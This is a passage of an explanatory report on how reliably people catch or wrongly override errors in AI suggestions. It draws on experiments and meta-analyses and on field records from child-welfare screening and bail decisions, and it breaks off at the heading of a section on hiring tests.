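Telling people that rare errors have serious consequences may only partly solve the problem of missed errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when these targets carried a larger reward, but how often a target appeared affected performance more than the reward did.

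Real checks also vary in length. *Counting the Bandages* models a reviewer searching a draft that may contain one error. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. Another minute of searching is worthwhile only while the chance that an undiscovered error remains is above

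e* = κ ÷ (c − R)

The best checking time is κ × ln(e/e*) if the AI's error rate e is above the cut-off e*, and zero if it is below. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, e* is 0.85%.

| AI error rate | Best checking time per draft | Share of errors missed | Errors left in 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 50 |

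As the AI improves from 20% wrong to 1% wrong, this reviewer saves 15 minutes per draft and lets through exactly as many errors as before. The under-correction rate rises from 4% to 85%, even though the reviewer is neither complacent nor too trusting. So a high under-correction rate among people using a very accurate AI is weak evidence of automation bias unless researchers also know how much time and effort the checks take and how much harm the errors would have done.

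The number of errors stays constant at 85 in the model because it assumes that a search can always be a little more thorough. On the emissions screen, where a careful reader can finish checking a value, the number could fall to zero. The constant number is also only a prediction for ideal reviewers and was not observed in real ones.

In many workplaces, someone other than the reviewer loses time to a missed error. If the reviewer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, their personal cut-off rises to 10%. With an AI that is wrong on 5% of drafts, they would have no selfish reason to check anything. If they checked nothing, 500 errors would get through in 10,000 drafts instead of 85.

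A reviewer can also misjudge the error rate. Someone who believes the AI is wrong on 1% of drafts, when the true figure is 10%, will spend less than a minute on each one instead of 12. They appear to work faster, but they lose 33.5 minutes per draft once the extra errors are included. If they overestimated the error rate tenfold, they would lose only about 7 minutes, so with these figures it is safer to trust the AI too little than too much.

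To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% cut-off, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors. The result would apply only to the same kind of work and only while the AI stayed the same. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment also had an accuracy figure from an earlier validation, and most of them did not notice when it stopped being true.

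## Trials of ways to make human review more reliable

Organisations often can't control how often an AI is wrong, but they can decide when reviewers see its suggestions, what appears beside them and which cases need human review. Most of the changes researchers have tried aim to reduce under-correction, so it matters whether they also increase over-correction.

### Making people think before they accept

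A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions for AI suggestions with 199 online workers.

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Participants could catch the error by noticing that the AI's list of ingredients left out, for example, a portion of rice.

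Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forced designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. Others worked without AI. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The third row is an estimate based on the other published figures and the fact that three of every 12 scored meals had a wrong suggestion.

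| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forced designs reduced under-correction by 16 percentage points and raised over-correction by about five, from 28% to 33%. From these rates, d′, which measures how well people distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones, was about 0.2 when they saw the suggestion immediately and 0.5 with the forced designs. People therefore became more selective as well as more cautious. If the designs had only made some participants ignore the AI, and enough had done so to explain the extra right answers where the AI was wrong, accuracy where the AI was right would have fallen to about 57%, rather than the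 observed 67%.

Overall accuracy stayed about the same only because the AI was wrong so often. At these rates, the forced designs raise accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than about 21% of suggestions. If it were wrong on 5%, they would lower accuracy by about four points. Much of the harm from wrong suggestions also remained, since people working alone chose correctly on 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong.

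Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forced designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors and students who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion did no better than those who saw it straight away.

The designs may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that people with more of it benefited more. They did when both choices were counted, the ingredient and its replacement. When only the ingredient was counted, the two groups improved about equally on cases where the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% correct in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other. Participants also found the forced designs more complex, which could matter to people who use them all day.

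Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with little need for cognition. One possible reason is that pausing helps only when people have evidence that can show the suggestion is wrong. A person who pauses over a photograph can find the rice in it, but nothing in a patient's file settles whether the patient will be violent.

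### Explanations that make checking easier

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Developers have often hoped that explanations would make review more reliable by helping reviewers spot bad reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead take its presence as a general sign that the AI is competent.

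An explanation that makes reviewers accept more AI suggestions, whether right or wrong, reduces over-correction but increases under-correction. If the AI is usually right, this can improve accuracy even though reviewers are no better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. Someone solving a maze will be tempted to accept the AI's answer if checking it means searching for a route, because that takes as long as solving the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can see at once whether the line crosses a wall. Few people would read a paragraph about how the AI reached its answer, because it might take longer to read than the maze takes to solve.

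Their five studies, with 731 participants, supported this account. *AI Watchdog* summarises them as showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reads the same studies slightly more broadly, concluding that explanations can also help by making a check more worthwhile.

This account helps explain why the effects of explanations have varied so much. Readers can't tell from highlighted words whether a hotel review is fake. With the court assistant's citations, law students could go straight to the evidence, and they made fewer mistakes of both kinds. An easy, conclusive check should reduce both kinds because a reviewer who completes it can see whether a suggestion is right or wrong.

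It is less clear how much of its work an AI should show. *AI Watchdog* describes one experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and even less likely when they saw complete solutions. In another, an AI divided a data analysis into steps and assumptions that people could edit, and they became better at verifying and steering the result. Shi and colleagues' editable subtasks did not have this benefit, perhaps because they gave raters more suggestions to accept but no easier way to test them.

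### Confidence figures, warnings, training and pay

Displaying an AI's confidence could help reviewers decide what to check more carefully. In the meal experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but they did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation. Reliability ratings did raise scores in the trial with 72 physicians. How useful these figures are depends on how well they separate right suggestions from wrong ones. If an AI is equally confident in both, reviewers who follow its confidence will check the wrong items.

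General warnings seem to do little by themselves, since the students in the flight simulator and the programmers were warned and still missed most of the planted errors. Neither experiment compared them with people who weren't warned, so the warnings may have prevented some misses.

Schroter and colleagues (2004) ran a randomised trial of training for reviewers at a medical journal, who were checking papers by other scientists rather than AI suggestions. Two groups were trained and a third was not, and all were then sent papers with planted errors. According to a summary on a site run by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Training did not change how long reviewers took, but it made them more likely to recommend rejection, so some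 of the improvement may have come from their being more ready to find fault.

A later review by Cochrane, which pools medical research, covered ten studies with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. It concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their methods and results.

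The effects of training might last longer if people kept receiving feedback. Beck and colleagues suggest placing seeded errors throughout a labelling task to see whether people detect them, and adapting the task accordingly. An organisation could also tell reviewers straight away when they miss one. This is promising because the programmers in the coding experiment improved after this kind of feedback, but reviewers who start to suspect seeded errors everywhere will reject more correct suggestions. The organisation would therefore need to track those rejections too. The seeded errors would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because practice at finding swapped digits may not help reviewers notice a broken reporting rule.

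In most of these experiments, the closest thing to accountability for reviewers is payment, and the small bonus in the emissions experiment had no clear effect.

### Separating the person who flags from the person who fixes

For tasks like the emissions tables, Beck and colleagues propose having one group of people flag wrong suggestions and another correct them. The first group would then have no reason to accept a doubtful value just to avoid typing a new one.

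Their experiment tested only the first half of this arrangement. Some participants marked errors without correcting them, but no second group reviewed the values they flagged. We can roughly estimate what a second group would receive from the rates in Beck's regression. If an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 values, people who only flag would catch about 35 errors, compared with 32 for people who also have to type corrections. Those who only flag would also wrongly flag about 367 correct values, compared with 296.

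The second group would therefore get about 400 flagged values, more than 90% of them correct. If they knew that a colleague had marked each value as wrong, they might look for a fault and change a correct figure. Lyberg and colleagues' work on checking survey codes suggests that people defer to an earlier human judgement too. An organisation could reduce this risk by mixing unflagged values into the second group's work, or by having them extract each figure without seeing the AI's value or the flag.

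The numbers are pessimistic because participants so often rejected the right value on the BlackBerry table. If people flagged only 10% of right values, as they did on the clearer tables, the second group would face about 95 false alarms. The proposal therefore depends on reviewers who are already good at telling right values from wrong ones.

### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation can also change which cases people review. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a rule for which cases a person should decide and tested it on fact-checking. Two of the three researchers also worked on the experiment with radiologists reading chest X-rays.

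In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for every correct verdict, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

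If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, then choosing the likelier verdict will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see x. The rule follows directly:

let the AI decide if the larger of x and 1 − x is greater than V(x); otherwise ask a person

At x = 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI could do no better than chance, so a person should decide. At x = 81%, people were right about 78% of the time. They would have done better by accepting the AI's verdict, so they overruled it too readily. The accuracy lines for people and the AI crossed at x = 33% and x = 69%. Under the rule, people decide the statements between those values and the AI decides the rest.

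The second stage compared this rule with alternatives. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also includes the AI's accuracy without human involvement.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People, for every statement | No AI probability for the statement | 68.9% |
| People, for every statement | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
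| The AI, for every statement | – | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | No AI probability for the statement | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI gave better results than having people review everything. With the work divided, showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added almost nothing, since a probability near 50% contains little information. Organisations could leave the suggestion out in such cases with little loss and get a judgement the AI has not influenced. In the fifth arrangement, people decided every statement but saw one of only three probabilities, for likely false, uncertain or likely true. They did as well (72.5%) as people who saw the exact probability.

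People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this did little harm to people's own judgement. Overconfidence was the larger problem, as 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. Under the researchers' model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting them to weigh the AI's evidence properly would add only 0.1.

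The radiologists, by contrast, judged the value of their own readings well but gave the AI too little weight, Moehring explains in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves. If so, fact-checkers might benefit from seeing how often they are wrong when they feel certain, and radiologists from seeing how often the AI is right.

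Under this rule, the AI alone decided a little over half of the statements. The published figures imply that about 15% of those verdicts were wrong, and nobody had a chance to catch the errors. That may be acceptable for a trivia statement but not for a cancer scan. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can apply the same method with a different goal, but it would have to estimate V again. The rule also depends on the AI's probabilities staying accurate, and the accuracy figure in the heart-sound experiment did not stay accurate.

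Better models leave less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. If people had the final say on all of them, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. The best division of work between people and Sol would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. It would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o.

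Even the 86.4% is probably too low. The researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 resulted from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

### Using an AI to look for errors

Language models may be able to find errors for human reviewers. For the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 models in autumn 2026 on medical papers with planted errors. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors and the weakest found more than half, while human reviewers had found 27% in a 2008 study of the same papers.

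The models' training data could have included material about the old papers, so the team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. Detection rates on these trials reached 99%. The models had no internet access, so they could not compare the altered papers with the originals. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

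The gap of 69 percentage points still exaggerates the difference in ability. The 607 human reviewers did not know that the papers contained planted errors, and nobody had asked them to list every mistake. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in how a trial assigned patients can recommend rejection and stop reading, whereas a language model continues through the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist quoted by Geekweek, called the comparison somewhat unfair for this reason. The models also had the benefit of today's standards for clinical trials, some of which were not yet in general use in 2008. A fairer test would give present-day reviewers and the models the same papers and the same instruction to find every error.

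The human reviewers still did poorly. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that experienced reviewers for a leading medical journal found an average of between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors in each paper. That is 29% to 33%, slightly more than the 27% in the newer comparison, which may count the errors differently. Stopping early probably explains some of the errors they overlooked or left out.

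Detection rates also leave out false alarms. The models reported faults in 14% to 29% of papers without planted errors. Some of these reports may have been right, since the models also reported faults in unaltered papers from leading journals, most often conclusions that the results did not support.

If a model with these rates checked 1,000 papers, 50 of which contained a serious error, it would flag about 48 of those 50 and between 133 and 276 of the sound ones. A reviewer would then have to judge each flag, and could wrongly accept or reject it like any other AI suggestion. A flag that names a specific fault makes the reviewer's job easier by giving them something to check. But they may stop looking for faults that the model didn't mention, as the students in the flight simulator did when their aid gave no alert.

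People may also prefer an AI's review for reasons other than the errors it finds. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a comparison by Harvard researchers Gary King and Steven Worthington. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI's in 87% of their judgements. A second AI chose the AI's review every time. The editors rated the quality of the reviews, so the result doesn't show how many errors either side missed.

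### Better judgement or only a different threshold

Explanations that make suggestions easy to check seem most likely to help reviewers tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, because they provide evidence about the particular suggestion under review. Forced pauses helped in the meal experiment, where the photograph already contained the evidence, but did not reliably help elsewhere. Showing a confidence figure can also help, provided that the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Feedback on deliberately planted errors might help too, though the programmers' improvement is only indirect evidence of this.

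Explanations that only make an AI seem competent make people more willing to accept its suggestions, right or wrong. People become less willing to accept them when they can flag errors without having to fix them. Training for peer reviewers probably improved their ability to spot errors and also made them more willing to reject, since those who took it found more errors and recommended rejection more often. Warnings and reminders don't show which suggestions are wrong, so at best they make people look more closely at evidence they already have.

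A stricter threshold can still be worthwhile if someone reliable examines everything that reviewers flag. Selective automation and AI error-finders change which cases people see, without requiring them to become better judges. Their success depends on what the AI gets wrong in the cases nobody looks at.

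## Analyses that pool many experiments

Many experiments on human review had few participants or only a handful of wrong suggestions, so chance could explain some of the differences between their results. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by taking a weighted average of results from many experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people did a task with and without generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the search as new papers appear.

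On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had already found this pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI.

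| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The numbers are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. It puts accuracy, error counts and minutes on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

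The two analyses share almost no papers, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to older AI. The sizes of the effects are less certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update, from 54 experiments, report how the AI performed alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each step of the agents' work.

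### Beating the person and losing to the AI

One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. Two of those tasks show how a person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

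Across the 106 experiments, people and AI working together did better on average than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, a plausible explanation that they did not test directly.

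The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results and did not differ significantly from zero.

Comparing a human-AI team with whichever partner does better alone is useful to an organisation that could let the AI decide by itself. Where the law or safety requires a person, the team's gain over people alone may matter more. The comparison with the better partner also slightly understates the team's benefit, because researchers use the higher of two measured scores, which is more likely to have been raised by luck.

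A more serious gap for human review is that overall scores don't show how many AI errors people caught. In 100 hotel reviews, the AI gets 27 wrong. People could have scored 69% by correcting none of those errors and changing four right answers to wrong ones, or by correcting 13 errors and changing 17 right answers to wrong ones. In the bird task, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 answers.

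The update also found larger gains where people and AI did different parts of the work, which fits the fact-checking trial in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat such differences as ideas to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

The averages may also be disappointing because participants seldom learned whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

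In experiments where the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, they may have done better (g = 0.30), though the estimate is also consistent with no gain. This suggests that people need to see outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe. The evidence is tentative because only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study in the pool assigned feedback at random.

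### How much wrong advice raises clinical errors

An older review, *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), did separate the cases where the advice was wrong. It examined research on computer systems that advise people, with a focus on healthcare. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the main estimate, which is that people who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received no advice. For example, if clinicians alone would get 30% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise the figure to about 38%.

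That increase looks small beside the mammography results, partly because Goddard compared wrong advice with no advice rather than with correct advice. The figure comes from only four studies. In three of them people had a single task, so wrong advice can mislead people even when nothing else competes for their attention.

Four papers also recorded how often people abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice, which happened in 6% to 11% of all cases. These rates are hard to interpret because few of the studies stated how often the system was wrong. A 6% rate means that people were misled by a fifth of the system's errors if it was wrong in 30% of cases, but by three-fifths if it was wrong in 10%. Goddard found few studies that set out to measure the effect of wrong advice. Clinical researchers had paid far more attention to doctors who ignored their systems.

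### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues found that people often ignored the AI's advice in their ten datasets, which contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, detecting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

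When advice contradicted their own answer, people followed it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They usually kept their own answer in both cases, and their ability to tell right advice from wrong was modest (d′ of about 0.43).

In Berger and colleagues' alternative, a person and the AI answer separately, so nobody has to judge the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. With two possible answers, this is a majority vote among the AI and two people.

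The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The gain depended entirely on the cases where the AI was right.

| Accuracy of the tie-breaker procedure | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people who saw the AI's advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| Compared with people working alone | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

Simple algebra explains why the bottom row is nearly symmetric. Suppose each person working alone has a probability p of being right, and the two people's mistakes are unrelated. When the AI is right, the vote is wrong only if both people are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)². When the AI is wrong, the vote is right only if both people are right, so its accuracy is p². Compared with one person's accuracy of p, the vote gains p(1 − p) in the first case and loses the same amount in the second. With p = 0.7, that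 is 21 percentage points either way.

The procedure therefore improves overall accuracy because the AI is usually right, here in 77% of cases. It is a poor choice for catching AI errors, since two people must independently contradict the AI to overturn it, and one person working alone would have caught more. In 1,000 cases like these, using the tie-breaker instead of advice would save about 80 right answers but miss about 27 more AI errors. Advice becomes the better choice if missing an AI error does more than about three times as much harm as losing a right answer.

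An organisation looking for errors could instead treat every disagreement as a possible error and send it to someone with the time and skill to settle it. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best people as tie-breakers. When a weak first person had a strong tie-breaker, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points, but with a weak tie-breaker it was about one point worse. Even an excellent tie-breaker never sees the cases where the first person independently makes the same mistake as the AI.

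Getting independent answers also takes more work than checking. Someone must do every case from scratch, and a second person must do between 20% and 49% of them, depending on the dataset. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing answers that people had already given, so nobody worked as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might take more care.

### Verifying a suggestion and taking advice

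People in these datasets seem much more stubborn than the radiologists whom wrong suggestions misled, or the online workers who followed 64% of wrong suggestions about meals. Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. As in the bird-label example, the 80% leaves out AI errors that people had already made themselves. On average, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases. People disagreed with its wrong answer in 13% of all cases, which leaves 10% in which they had already made the same mistake. If they then switched to the AI's answer in a fifth of the 13%, they ended up with its wrong answer on roughly 55% of its errors. This figure is rough because it combines averages from very different tasks.

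Taking advice and verifying a suggestion also have different defaults. A person who does nothing keeps their initial answer when taking advice, but usually leaves the AI's answer in the record when verifying a suggestion. The same reluctance to make a change would therefore look like stubbornness in the advice task and deference in the verification task. The emissions experiment fits this account, because participants marked fewer values as wrong when they had to type a replacement.

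It is less clear whether answering first explains the difference. The best support comes from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, which compared two ways of presenting advice. People followed the AI less when they answered first and saw its advice only if it contradicted them. Under that presentation, they kept 84% of their right answers when the advice was wrong and gave up 59% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. They distinguished right advice from wrong much better than people in the ten datasets did, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two presentations.

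Other experiments weaken this reading:

- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy still fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6. These losses are modest, but no group saw the feedback first, so answering first may or may not have limited them.
- In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first did no better against wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion immediately.
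- The radiologists who gave the AI too little weight on chest X-rays had its prediction on the screen from the start.

The ten datasets cannot settle whether people have to commit to an answer first to be stubborn about AI advice. In six of them, the same people answered without AI before they saw its advice, although in the two colonoscopy datasets they did so at least two weeks earlier. The other four compare separate groups with and without AI. Berger and colleagues report similar stubbornness in all ten, which would suggest that committing first isn't necessary. But in the four group comparisons, they counted the adoption rate as zero wherever everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. Nobody in those cases had a different answer to give up, so this choice makes people look more stubborn than they were.

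Knowledge and confidence probably explain more of the difference than whether people answer before seeing the suggestion. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study also answered first, but they knew little about the subjects and still went wrong on most of the questions that the model got wrong. Answering first gives reviewers something to compare with the suggestion, but this helps little if their first answer is a guess.

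## Records of human review in working systems

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who knew they were taking part in a study. Records from courts, employers, hospitals and software firms cover experienced staff making decisions with real consequences. Errors in these settings also occur at their natural rate, usually far below the rate in experiments.

These records rarely include the right answers, so a low override rate may mean that the suggestions were good or that people didn't check them, and a high rate may mean that the suggestions were poor or that people rejected good ones. To tell these apart, researchers look for unusual circumstances that reveal which suggestions were wrong, or what would have happened if people had decided differently.

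### Child welfare workers with faulty risk scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home fell in the top three of the model's 20 bands, the screen also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label. The worker could then decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

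*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a system in which some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model sometimes used false information. The paper compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. These accidental errors were similar to deliberately planted ones, which would have been unethical to use in real work.

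Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those where the label was wrong. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly.

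The workers seem to have been right about many of the underestimated families. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county later offered services to more than half of those with an underestimated score and to 15% of the rest.

This is the best field evidence that people can catch an AI's errors. The workers were doing their normal job, nobody had planted the errors, and overriding a mandatory label took extra effort. The workers also took the tool into account. After its introduction, the share of calls investigated stayed at about 45% overall but rose from 58% to 71% among families who qualified for the mandatory label.

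Workers were still only modestly able to tell correct mandatory labels from wrong ones. If they accepted about 71% of the correct labels, as the overall rate suggests, and 57% of the wrong ones, d′ was only about 0.4. Deference to the label doesn't explain all of the 57%, because workers would have investigated many of those families without any label.

It is also unclear how often workers noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, where the information that the model had misread was still correct. Someone who decided from these sources and barely glanced at the score would have "overridden" many wrong scores without detecting an error. The result for the child is the same either way, but as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, a county that trained new workers with the tool from the start might not get the same protection, because the workers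 in their study had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

De-Arteaga and colleagues could determine what the score should have been, but not whether it would have been wise to follow even a correct score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this harder question for bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

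The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Defendants released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than those released in line with a recommendation. The overrides were not necessarily mistakes, since a judge who finds the algorithm too strict will knowingly accept more risk.

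It is hard to compare judges with the algorithm fairly because nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would also have released 80, including ten whom the judge detained. Of the 70 whom both would release, nine missed court or were arrested again. If all ten detained people would have behaved well, the algorithm's rate is 9 out of 80, or 11%. If none would have, it is 19 out of 80, or 24%. The judge may therefore have done better or worse than the algorithm. In the real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98% under these two extreme assumptions.

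Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random, and different judges see similar people. Some judges release nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to 100% release. They estimated that if judges released everybody, including those they actually detained, there would be misconduct in about 14.7% of cases, or 13.5% with a different way of drawing the line. They repeated this for groups below various risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

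They then compared each judge with the algorithm set to release people at the same rate. Because both are equally lenient, the comparison measures how well each distinguishes between cases, separately from the threshold for release.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

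The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

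Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably which ones did. A court would therefore struggle to use this finding to choose its judges. The judges also usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the results may not apply to judges who question defendants at length.

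Two other studies of bail decisions suggest that blame influences how judges use an algorithm. Albright compared cases with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges who follow a recommendation are less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice. Public scrutiny seems to have made them more willing to detain defendants, but no better at recognising bad advice.

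### Managers who overruled a hiring test

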